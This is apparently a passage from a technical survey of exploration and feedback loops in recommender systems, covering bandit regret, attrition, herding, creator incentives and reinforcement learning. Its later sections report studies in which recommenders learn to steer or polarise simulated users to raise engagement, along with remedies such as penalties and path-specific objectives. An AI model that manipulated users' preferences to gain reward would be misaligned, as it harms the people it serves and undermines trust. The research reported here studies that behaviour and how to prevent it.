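Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a more general case in which a user's whole history matters. In each round, the platform shows a menu $S$ of $k$ items out of $n$, and the user picks one. The user's memory $v$ records what share of past choices went to each item. Each item has a score $f_i(v)$ that depends on this memory, and the user picks item $i$ with probability

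$$\frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j\in S}f_j(v)}.$$

If a comedy has a score of 0.8 and a repair video 0.2, the user picks the comedy four times out of five. Watching more comedies may raise or lower either score. The platform doesn't know the functions $f_i$ in advance, and the value it gets from each item can change from round to round.

Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret compared with the best fixed way of choosing menus. This holds even if the platform knows the functions exactly, because it doesn't know which items will be valuable later. In their example, items A and B are valuable at first, so the platform initially does best by offering those two. Later, C may become the only valuable item. Users will then pick C often enough only if they have been choosing it all along, so the platform should have offered B and C from the start. But preparing for C this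 way loses value throughout if the change never comes, and a platform that waits for the change can't build up users' taste for C in time.

They therefore use a less demanding benchmark, the best mix of choices that the platform could produce from any history with suitable menus. The mix must also be varied enough. Their algorithm first steers the user towards a nearly even mix of items, learns how the scores respond there, and then optimises its menus. Its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, under two main conditions:

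- Every item keeps a score of at least some λ > 0, so the user never rejects anything completely.
- The platform can work out the scores for all histories from behaviour near one of them. This is possible if the scores are polynomials of limited degree, for example, but not if they can change abruptly in a region that the platform hasn't explored.

The second condition matters a great deal for discovery because it lets the platform predict how someone would behave after a year of opera without showing them opera for that long. The guarantee holds only if the prediction is correct.

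The benchmark also excludes any mix of choices that is not available from every history. Suppose a user would choose opera half the time after a long introduction to it, but from other histories no menu would lead to that much opera. The benchmark excludes that mix, so the platform can have low regret without ever discovering that the user could have become an opera lover.

Agarwal and Brown see an argument for variety in these results. If every item keeps a high enough minimum score, the platform can come close to any sufficiently varied mix, whatever the user's history. Concentrating on a few items may lead the user to preferences that are hard to reverse.

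### What reversibility contributes

In the 2022 model, a user's memory gives every past choice equal weight, so old habits fade slowly. Suppose that 80% of someone's first 10,000 choices were comedies. If the person then chooses only other videos, it takes another 10,000 choices for comedies to fall to 40% of the total. Each large change in the share takes a number of choices proportional to the length of the history so far. If the platform has to observe behaviour at many very different histories, the time it needs can therefore grow exponentially with the number of histories.

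*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models users whose older choices affect their preferences less over time. Each new choice multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by γ, so the effective memory is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ choices. With γ = 0.99, memory covers about 100 choices, and the weighted share of comedies in a user's history falls from 80% to 40% after only 69 choices of other genres.

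A platform can achieve a much wider range of targets when users' memories fade. Suppose users like an item more as it becomes familiar, roughly in proportion to its share of their memory, and the length of memory grows with T but more slowly than T. The platform can then achieve sublinear regret compared with almost any mix of items, including mixes it can reach only by building up a taste. It can move users' preferences towards a promising mix and move them back if the result is poor.

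Faster forgetting can make learning harder. The methods for general preferences depend on the user's memory changing slowly enough for the platform to measure how the user behaves in roughly the same state. If memory covers only a fixed number of choices, a few clicks can change that state completely. Agarwal and Brown prove that, for general smooth preferences, regret can then grow faster than any polynomial in the number of items, even if the items' values never change. This problem again doesn't arise when preferences rise with familiarity, as long as the items' values don't change too often.

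Knowing the user perfectly may not be enough either. The 2024 paper shows that computing the value of the best self-sustaining mix is NP-hard. A mix is self-sustaining if it keeps the user's memory in a state where the platform can continue to produce that mix. No efficient method is known for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, model a user whose interest in an item rises slightly after each click and falls slightly when the user ignores it. Under some conditions, interests grow without limit, even if the user's reactions include random noise or the system chooses every item at random, although random selection makes the growth much slower. People may also lose an interest for reasons outside the platform.

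Occasional resets of a user's interests limit how much repeated clicks can raise them. With the average step of 0.005 that Khritankov and Pilkevich use, a 1% chance of a complete reset in each round keeps the expected interest in an item below about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 62%. Without resets, 2,000 clicks would raise interest by about 10, enough to make a click almost certain. These results come from a mathematical model and simulations with small sets of items, and the researchers leave estimating how often real interests reset to future work.

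Resets and fading memory both give a system another chance to measure an option's value. Arora, Dekel and Tewari compare bounded memory to a condition studied by Ryabko and Hutter (2008), who proved that a system can eventually learn to act well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. De Farias and Megiddo (2006) similarly assume that, at any point, showing one option for long enough will reveal its true value.

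A platform can't easily check whether its users meet this condition. Suppose the feed switches a cynical user from clickbait to quality videos, and engagement is still 0.2 after ten visits. The log so far would be the same whether the user recovers on the eleventh visit or never recovers.

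## What if past recommendations decide who gives feedback next?

A feed can misjudge an option even if nobody's tastes change, because its past recommendations influence who visits next. A news site that publishes mostly liberal articles will probably attract more liberal readers, and its log will then contain mostly their reactions. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019) analyze how this affects bandit algorithms in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*.

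### Satisfied users bring in others like them

In their model, each user visits once, and the platform can't tell in advance which options the user likes. A user who likes option $a$ clicks on it with probability $\mu_a$, and a user who doesn't like it never clicks. The probability that the next visitor likes option $a$ is

$$\lambda_a(t)=\frac{\big(S_a(t-1)+\theta_a\big)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{b}\big(S_b(t-1)+\theta_b\big)^{\alpha}},$$

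where $S_a(t-1)$ is the total reward that option $a$ has earned so far, $\theta_a$ is its popularity at the start, and α controls how strongly past success attracts similar users.

Suppose two videos each have a starting weight of 1, and α is 1. Video A gets a click from 90% of the people who like it, and B from 50% of the people who like it. At first, half of visitors like A and half like B, so A's click rate is 45% and B's is 25%. If B happens to get nine clicks before A gets any, B's weight becomes 10 while A's stays at 1, and the chance that the next visitor likes A drops to one in eleven. A's click rate then falls to 0.9/11, or about 8%, and B's rises to about 45%.

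Both figures are accurate for the current visitors. But if the feed had shown only A from the start, people who like A would have dominated the audience, and A's click rate would have approached 90%, while B's can never exceed 50%. Shah and colleagues therefore measure regret against a platform that always showed the best option and built up an audience for it, which makes their measure a form of policy regret.

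Re-weighting the log by propensity would not correct the 8% figure, because propensities describe which option the feed showed, not who was there to see it. The platform would need to divide by the share of visitors who like A, which gives 0.082 × 11 = 0.9. To know that share, it would have to know α and the starting weights.

### Why UCB can fail here

When feedback is independent, UCB returns to a neglected option often enough to correct early bad luck. Shah and colleagues prove that in this model, UCB has a positive probability of never collecting a reward from the best option, so its expected regret is linear. This holds for every α above zero, even when the effect on who arrives is weak.

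UCB keeps showing A, but too rarely. Suppose A's first 120 showings all fail and B's average is about 0.5. With the margin for error that Shah and colleagues use in their simulations, A's score stays below 0.5 until about visit 22,000. By then B has about 11,000 clicks, so only about one visitor in 11,000 likes A. If A fails another 120 times, its next showing comes no earlier than visit 485 million. The chance of success falls so quickly from one showing to the next that the chances add up to a finite number, so there is a positive probability that every showing fails. The theorem doesn't establish how large that probability is.

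More exploration helps less than one might expect. The table shows how regret grows with the number of visits T under three strengths of the effect, ignoring constants. The exponent of 0.36 is for videos A and B.

| Algorithm | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\log^2 T$ | $\log^2 T$ |
| UCB | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Random exploration, then commitment | at least $\sqrt{T}\log T$ | at least $T^{0.36}$ | $T$ |
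| Balanced Exploration | close to the best possible | close to the best possible | close to the best possible |

Random exploration gives each video about half the showings, but it doesn't keep the audience evenly split. A video that gets early clicks by chance attracts more people who like it, and they click it more in later random showings. Under independent feedback, doubling the exploration phase squares the bound on the probability of committing to the wrong video. Here, with α = 1, the probability that A still has no clicks after τ random visits is at least of order $\tau^{-1.8}$, so doubling the phase divides that bound by only about 3.5. If α is above 1, A may get only a few clicks however long the random showings continue, while B's clicks grow without limit.

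### Balanced Exploration

Shah and colleagues propose an algorithm, Balanced Exploration, that prevents the audience from tilting while the platform is still learning:

1. Show the option with the fewest rewards so far, breaking ties at random.
2. Continue until every option has earned $n$ rewards, where $n$ grows slightly faster than log T.
3. From then on, show the option that needed the fewest showings to reach $n$.

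If B gets the first click, the feed shows A until A has one too. The weights are then 2 for B and 1 for A, so a third of visitors like A, and A takes about 3.3 showings on average to catch up. Because the two click totals never differ by more than one, the audience stays close to evenly split, A's click rate stays near 0.45, and B's stays near 0.25. A needs about 222 showings to reach 100 clicks and B needs about 400, so comparing the showings correctly identifies A as the better video.

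The feed has to correct an imbalance early. If B already had nine clicks and A had none, A would need about 41 showings on average to catch up. If B had 9,999 clicks, A would need about 11,000 showings to get its first click.

Even the best algorithm does worse here than under independent feedback, where regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Any good algorithm has to collect about $\log T$ rewards from B before it can rule B out, and those rewards keep attracting people who like B. With $\alpha = 1$, such people make up about $(\log T)/t$ of the audience after $t$ further visits. The resulting loss, summed over all later visits, is of order $\log^2 T$.

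In simulations with up to 30,000 visits and two options that pleased 50% and 30% of the people who liked them, random exploration performed about as badly as UCB. Balanced Exploration was fairly insensitive to its settings. A refined version drops an option once its estimate is clearly worse, closing the small remaining gap to the best possible regret. But it requires α and the starting weights, and its results in the simulations depended heavily on a margin-of-error parameter.

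Shah and colleagues describe their model as a benchmark and acknowledge that many platforms have some information about their users. A feed that can identify people who like A can compare the videos among those people, even if there are few of them. Shah and colleagues also measure success by total rewards. When the platform settles on A, almost everyone who arrives eventually likes A, and regret is low partly because people who like B have stopped coming, even though a personalised feed could serve both groups.

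### Users who leave after a bad recommendation

Recommendations also affect who stays. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, study users who may leave for good whenever they don't click. If everyone has the same tastes, clicks on option $a$ with probability $P_a$, and leaves after not clicking with probability $\Lambda_a$, a feed that always shows $a$ can expect

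$$\frac{P_a}{\Lambda_a(1-P_a)}$$

clicks from each user. Suppose comedy has a click rate of 0.6, but half of the people who don't click on it leave. News has a click rate of 0.5, and only a tenth of those who don't click leave. Comedy then earns 0.6/(0.5 × 0.4) = 3 clicks per user, and news earns 0.5/(0.1 × 0.5) = 10.

Exploration loses many more clicks when recommendations can drive users away. If the feed shows one of the news readers video C, which has a click rate of 0.2 and drives away half of those who don't click, that reader's expected number of clicks drops from 10 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.2. If recommendations never drove anyone away, showing C once would reduce expected clicks by only 0.3.

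Past recommendations also distort the data. An example from Ben-Porat and colleagues has two types of user and two categories of article, say economics and sport. Every user leaves the first time they don't click on a recommended article.

| User type | Share of new users | Click rate for economics | Click rate for sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Y | 60% | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Among new users, sport has a higher click rate than economics, 0.394 against 0.368. But suppose the platform has always shown economics and now tests sport on users who have already clicked five times. About 92% of them are type X, because most type Y users have left. In this group, the click rate is 0.48 for economics and 0.40 for sport, so the platform would keep economics, even though most new users prefer sport. A test on new users would avoid this mistake, unless earlier recommendations had also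 changed who arrives.

Each click on sport makes type X slightly more likely, so the platform earns the most clicks by showing sport seven times and then switching to economics for anyone who is still there. A policy that always shows one category has regret that grows linearly with the number of users, but the rate is only about 12 clicks per million users for sport, compared with about 17,000 for economics.

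Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the platform can learn when to switch by running a UCB-style algorithm on a short list of possible switching points. Over T users, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The proof covers two user types and two categories, and assumes that users leave the first time they don't click. They leave open how to achieve low regret with more categories or when users sometimes stay after a bad recommendation.

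### Reactions that follow earlier reactions

Even when the same people visit and stay, their reactions may depend on how others reacted. Many sites show how many people have liked or downloaded an item, and users may respond to that number as well as to the item.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this by running several copies of the same music market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest, split at random among eight separate "worlds", also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

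The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

If reactions were independent, each song's share of downloads should have differed between worlds only by chance. Salganik and colleagues found that shares differed significantly more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Popular songs were also more dominant in all eight worlds than in that group. Both effects were larger in the second run. The songs that did best without download counts rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

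The second run is closer to a real feed, which ranks items as well as showing counts. But it can't separate the influence of other people's choices from the advantage of being at the top of the list. The average participant listened to fewer than four songs, so position probably mattered a lot. The two runs also had different participants, with 36% female in the first and 74% in the second.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which researchers showed 12,207 participants inverted popularity figures, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

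Early reactions can also influence later ones on a live website. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) describes an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. The next person to see a comment with an artificial positive rating was 32% more likely than usual to vote it up. These comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

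Artificial negative ratings had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative votes, but also more positive votes from people who apparently wanted to correct them, and the two effects cancelled out. Positive herding appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, fun or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiment, suggested that positive and negative ratings might have had different effects because of a general positive bias on this site.

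An early vote might affect later votes by changing people's opinions or by changing who votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could distinguish these effects because they observed the same users repeatedly. The manipulated ratings led more people to vote, but there was little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. The share of positive votes did change within some groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

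Herding makes extra feedback less informative. In an extreme case, nine visitors in ten copy a randomly chosen earlier reaction to a video, and the tenth reacts independently. The average reaction still approaches the true one eventually, but collecting a thousand times as many reactions only halves the typical error. With independent feedback, the same increase would reduce the error by a factor of about 32. UCB's margin for error is based on the faster rate, so the feed would treat its estimates as reliable much too soon.

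A platform can avoid part of this problem by hiding the counts from a random group of users, as Salganik and colleagues did to measure how appealing each song was. The platform would still have to show that group enough unfamiliar options. A ranking based on other people's clicks can also influence users even when the counts are hidden.

### Creators who stop, or never start

A feed also influences which options exist in future, because people who make videos need an audience. In one example, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) assumes that creators usually leave if they receive less than a tenth of all exposure.

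Recommending the content that each user values most gives Creator 1 an exposure of 200/210, Creator 2 10/210, and Creator 3 nothing. Under the example's formula, Creator 2 then has about a 0.5% chance of staying, and if Creator 2 leaves, the users who valued that creator's work lose it. A guaranteed minimum exposure for everyone would keep Creator 2, but it would also force the platform to show Creator 3, whose work has little value for any user.

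Other creators may never start making videos. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models newcomers who decide how much effort to put into their work before the platform has any data on them. Suppose extra effort raises a video's click rate from 0.3 to 0.5, and the creator thinks the effort is worthwhile only if it brings more than ten extra clicks. If the creator counts only on trial showings, there must be more than 10/0.2 = 50 of them to justify the effort. With no trial showings, a newcomer has no reason to make the video. In the paper's model, too, a larger trial increases the return on effort, even for creators who don't win a regular place in the feed.

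The learning algorithm can also affect the quality of what established creators make. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023) models creators who compete for recommendations and adjust their work to the platform's algorithm. In the model, two standard online learning algorithms lead creators to produce low-quality content, while algorithms that punish low quality give them better incentives. Ordinary regret doesn't count this loss because it leaves out options that don't exist.

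Exploring for the sake of creators may leave users less satisfied in the short term. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) also finds this trade-off in a model where creators choose how often to post. Exploration can require many trial showings. Kwai, a short-video platform with over 100 million users, receives more than 4 million new videos a day, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025). Showing each one a hundred times would take 400 million showings a day, or about four per user.

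Field experiments have found mostly small responses from creators. In a test described in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022), Facebook randomly chose 2% of professional creators and showed their posts to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, but posted only 0.19% more. They already had followers, so the result is weak evidence about newcomers, for whom a first audience may matter much more.

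LinkedIn saw a larger effect when it changed its feed to direct more feedback to creators. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports that a simple version of this change increased the number of retained creators by 5.26%. A more advanced model added another 3.5%, but this was not statistically significant.

Creators may also take longer to respond than most experiments last. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week test in which a new ranking method increased the number of active creators by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. The weekly change in the more popular group rose from −0.2% to 0.24% and then 0.48%, and the researchers suggest that three weeks may have been too short. Kwai's researchers also found it hard to detect changes in creator activity in a single experiment, so they instead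 counted how many new videos reached 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 showings.

That count measures whether creators received an audience, not whether they made more videos because of it. Google's experiment with separate groups of users and creators, described earlier, provides more direct evidence, since creators whose videos received exploratory showings later produced more successful videos. But the researchers could count only uploaded videos, and none of these results include people who never posted a first video.

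## Does reinforcement learning explore further, or learn to steer users?

Some options have value only as part of a sequence. Suppose a course on boiler repair has ten parts, and a beginner gains nothing until they have watched all ten in order. A bandit algorithm that tried part seven on a new visitor would correctly measure a reward of zero.

Reinforcement learning adds a *state* to the bandit model. The state describes the user's current condition, such as how many parts of the course they have followed. Each choice earns a reward and may move the user to a different state. The standard model, a *Markov decision process* (MDP), has S states and A actions. In each state $s$, each action $a$ has an average reward $r(s,a)$ and a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving the user to state $s'$.

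A policy now assigns an action to each state, and the system looks for the policy with the highest long-run reward. The reversible clickbait example is an MDP with two states, and the current state is determined by what the feed showed last.

### Why random exploration fails

Suppose the feed can show five videos at each step of the course, and only one of them is the next part. After a wrong video, the user has to start again. Only finishing the course earns a reward, which is 1. A feed that picks at random finishes the course with probability $1/5^{10}$, or once in 9,765,625 attempts. Epsilon-greedy does no better, because every estimate stays at zero until the first success and so gives no information about which part comes next.

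A feed that tracks the state, meaning how far the user has got, can do far better. There are only 10 × 5 = 50 combinations of state and video. To test a video after three correct parts, the feed shows those three parts again and then the new video. If users always react the same way, testing all fifty combinations takes at most 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275 showings. Besides tracking the state, the feed must favor combinations it hasn't tried.

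### Optimism about whole plans

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer supply that reason with an algorithm called UCRL2, which applies UCB's optimism to entire policies. As Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the algorithm works in episodes:

1. Estimate from the log what each action earns in each state and where it leads.
2. Consider every MDP that fits these estimates within a margin of error, which shrinks as data accumulate.
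3. Among these, find the MDP that offers the highest average reward, and follow a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
4. Start a new episode once the current one has doubled the number of times the system has taken some action in some state.

If the feed has never tried a certain video after part three, almost any outcome is still plausible, including a large reward. The optimistic plan therefore shows the user the first three parts and then that video. If the result is poor, the MDP in which the video earns a large reward is no longer plausible, and the feed plans a different sequence.

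Regret here is $T\rho^*-\sum_t r_t$, where $\rho^*$ is the highest average reward that any policy can earn in the long run. The comparison is with a policy that creates its own history, so this measure resembles policy regret. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

The new quantity is the *diameter*,

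$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under policy } \pi\big].$$

D is the average time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route, for the pair of states that is furthest apart. In the course, D is 9, because a new user must watch nine parts before being ready for the tenth.

The bound is sublinear, so UCRL2 will eventually teach the course, but it gives little indication of how soon. With δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the total available reward until the feed has made about 134 billion showings. It must hold for every MDP with the same diameter and the same numbers of states and actions, including ones where each reaction is mostly noise. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for large enough problems, every algorithm has expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP, so some dependence on the diameter is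 unavoidable.

The number of states is a practical obstacle. A feed records only what it showed someone and how they reacted, not how much they have understood. It could treat the last ten videos as the state, but with five options for each video there are 9,765,625 such states, the same number that made random exploration impractical. Recommenders therefore compress the history into a short summary, and they can discover only sequences whose effects the summary captures.

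The MDP also has to stay the same. Jaksch and colleagues show that if it changes a limited number of times, restarting UCRL2 on a suitable schedule keeps regret to order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### When a user can't be brought back

Exploration can take a system into a bad part of the MDP, and Jaksch and colleagues note that returning may take up to D steps, where D is the MDP's diameter. Suppose a user who quits the service comes back after 1,000 rounds on average, whatever the platform does. The diameter is then at least 1,000. If the user never comes back, or if clickbait makes a user permanently cynical, the diameter and the regret bound are both infinite.

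A better algorithm would not restore the guarantee because, as in Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof, one early choice can ruin every later reward, and no algorithm can identify that choice beforehand.

A platform can still treat each new user as a separate trial. Jaksch and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Auer and Ortner in which regret grows only logarithmically with the number of trials, if every trial starts in the same state and has the same length.

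### The incentive to change users

This theory does not distinguish a user who has learned to repair a boiler from one who has become angrier about politics. In both cases, the system has moved the user to a state that produces more engagement. If partisans click more often than moderates, the policy with the highest long-run engagement may be one that turns moderates into partisans.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive, by changing what users like or who uses the service. Such changes can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake in time and so makes its own prediction false. But a news feed that makes its readers more predictable improves its score without getting better at serving the readers it started with.

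An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. If training rewards a feed only for predicting the next click, it doesn't reward the feed for making later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden* and built small tests to find out when it stays hidden.

In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Because training counts only the current reward, the program should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. One likely reason is that copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving higher rewards when the worst were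 replaced.

Another standard method, Q-learning, sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, the program cooperated 80–90% of the time, although its training ignored future rewards. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its estimates then credited those higher rewards to the current action instead of the previous one. A platform therefore can't assume that a system has no long-term incentives just because its designers set it to consider only the immediate reward.

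Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained to predict clicks. Showing a topic at the top of the page made users more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and shifted the user base faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones with the same accuracy, though at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers designed the simulated users to change, so the experiment shows only that the training method affects how much they change.

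### Simulations of systems that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning makes the incentive explicit because its objective includes later engagement. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) propose a test for whether a system acts on that incentive. They ask whether the system would have learned to recommend differently if its recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. If so, it exploits what they call *user tampering*.

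They simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to 0.75. The researchers based this on studies finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

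A Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions, mainly with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. It then showed left-wing articles for the rest of the session. Right-wing users got the reverse, while the centrist user, whom the system could not polarise, mostly got centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with partisan users the system had not been trained on.

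A rough calculation shows why the middle phase can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the strongly left-wing user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.75. Each of them gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing article would, a total loss of 2.4 clicks. Over the 15 recommendations in the second half of the session, the 0.35 increase in click probability adds 5.25 clicks.

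Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then kept to whichever source had done best. It did about as well as Q-learning. This concerns them because the Q-learning system learned to polarise users even though a safer policy was available. A platform with such users would therefore lose little by choosing the simpler policy, though that policy isn't entirely harmless, because its random phase also polarises people.

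Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such changes before a platform deploys a new recommender. They trained a model on past recommendations and choices, then used it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a different policy. They compared the result with the user's initial preferences and with the "natural" preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender does well if its users' choices would also have appealed to them under these reference preferences.

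The experiment again used simulated users, each with a preference represented by an angle that started near 130°. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those angles. The table gives the total value of the items users chose in a session, judged by three sets of preferences. The penalised recommenders counted all three equally in training.

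| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-term recommender also changed users' preferences, though less. The penalty kept the long-term recommender's users much closer to both reference points, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few companies would accept it willingly.

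These figures come from recommenders trained and judged with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real platform would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers did so, the penalised policy still scored higher than the unpenalised one, but the model's estimate of the unpenalised policy's total over the three measures was 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. The model was therefore least reliable for the policy that changed users most, which a platform would most need to detect.

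### Evidence from real users

None of these three studies involved real users. Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the incentive to steer users would change a long-term recommender's behaviour. The simulations show that a standard algorithm can learn to steer people when steering increases the algorithm's reward. We can't infer from them how often steering would do so on a real platform, or how much more effective it is than matching people's existing tastes.

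*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a related effect. It tested a temporary campaign that a platform ran as part of a content moderation effort to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The researchers link the lasting effect to changes in which categories the feed showed, and argue that persuasion or novelty alone would not explain it.

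This is evidence that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the platform started the change, so the experiment does not show that a recommender discovered by itself how to increase engagement by changing people.

### What the remedies give up

Shortening the horizon is the simplest way to ensure that the system gains nothing from changing a user, but a horizon of one visit also removes any reason to show part one of the repair course, since the reward comes nine videos later. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), a user called Bob values each conspiracy video at −100 until the first one converts him, and at +100 afterwards. The total value is zero after two videos and positive from the third. Any horizon long enough for the ten-part course is therefore also long enough to make converting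 Bob worthwhile.

Short horizons can also encourage harmful influence, as in the clickbait example. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence users.

Krueger and colleagues tested a different way to keep a system from changing users now to gain reward later. *Context swapping* trains several copies of a system and moves them between separate environments, so if one copy changes its environment, another gets the benefit. This worked well in the small tests, with some exceptions when there were few copies, but it didn't work in the news simulation. Where it works, it removes the reward for teaching someone a course as well as the reward for manipulating them.

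A more selective approach is to specify which parts of a user's state the system must not exploit. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls these parts *delicate*. Political beliefs are an example, because it is hard to say which beliefs a system should reward and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. The paper's method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. The system then gets no credit for results it achieves by changing someone's beliefs, but it can still pursue rewards in other ways.

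The system can still discover the repair course if designers treat political beliefs as delicate but knowledge of boilers as an ordinary part of the state. But it can't discover acquired tastes if designers treat taste as delicate. In the earlier example, a listener's reward from opera rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at the tenth consecutive showing. If comedy is the default and always earns 0.5, the method values opera at 0.2 however often the feed shows it, so the feed has no incentive to introduce such listeners to opera.

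The method removes the incentive to change users' beliefs, but the system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They also note that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects the method needs to calculate, so a platform would have to rely on assumptions about how its users change.

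Penalties such as those in the 2022 simulation can also prevent a system from developing acquired tastes in users. A random recommender would almost never show ten operas in a row, so opera is worth only 0.2 under both the initial and the natural preferences. Even for someone who has come to love it, opera scores 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 on the equally weighted objective, while comedy scores 1.5, so the penalised system would choose comedy. It would treat the repair course more favourably, because the user wanted a working boiler from the start.

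### Whose preferences count?

Whether it is a mistake to withhold opera depends on whether we ask the user before or after they have come to like it. The 2024 paper studies this choice with a version of the MDP in which the user's way of judging outcomes can itself change. It compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making users easier to satisfy |
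| Final | Those the user ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the user started with | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving how preferences develop |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little or nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm |
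| Privileged | A set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Feeds trained by reinforcement learning usually come closest to the real-time objective, because they count each click when it happens. Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can also lead to a bad result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences persuades him to become a poet and keeps him writing, even though he is now unhappy at every step.

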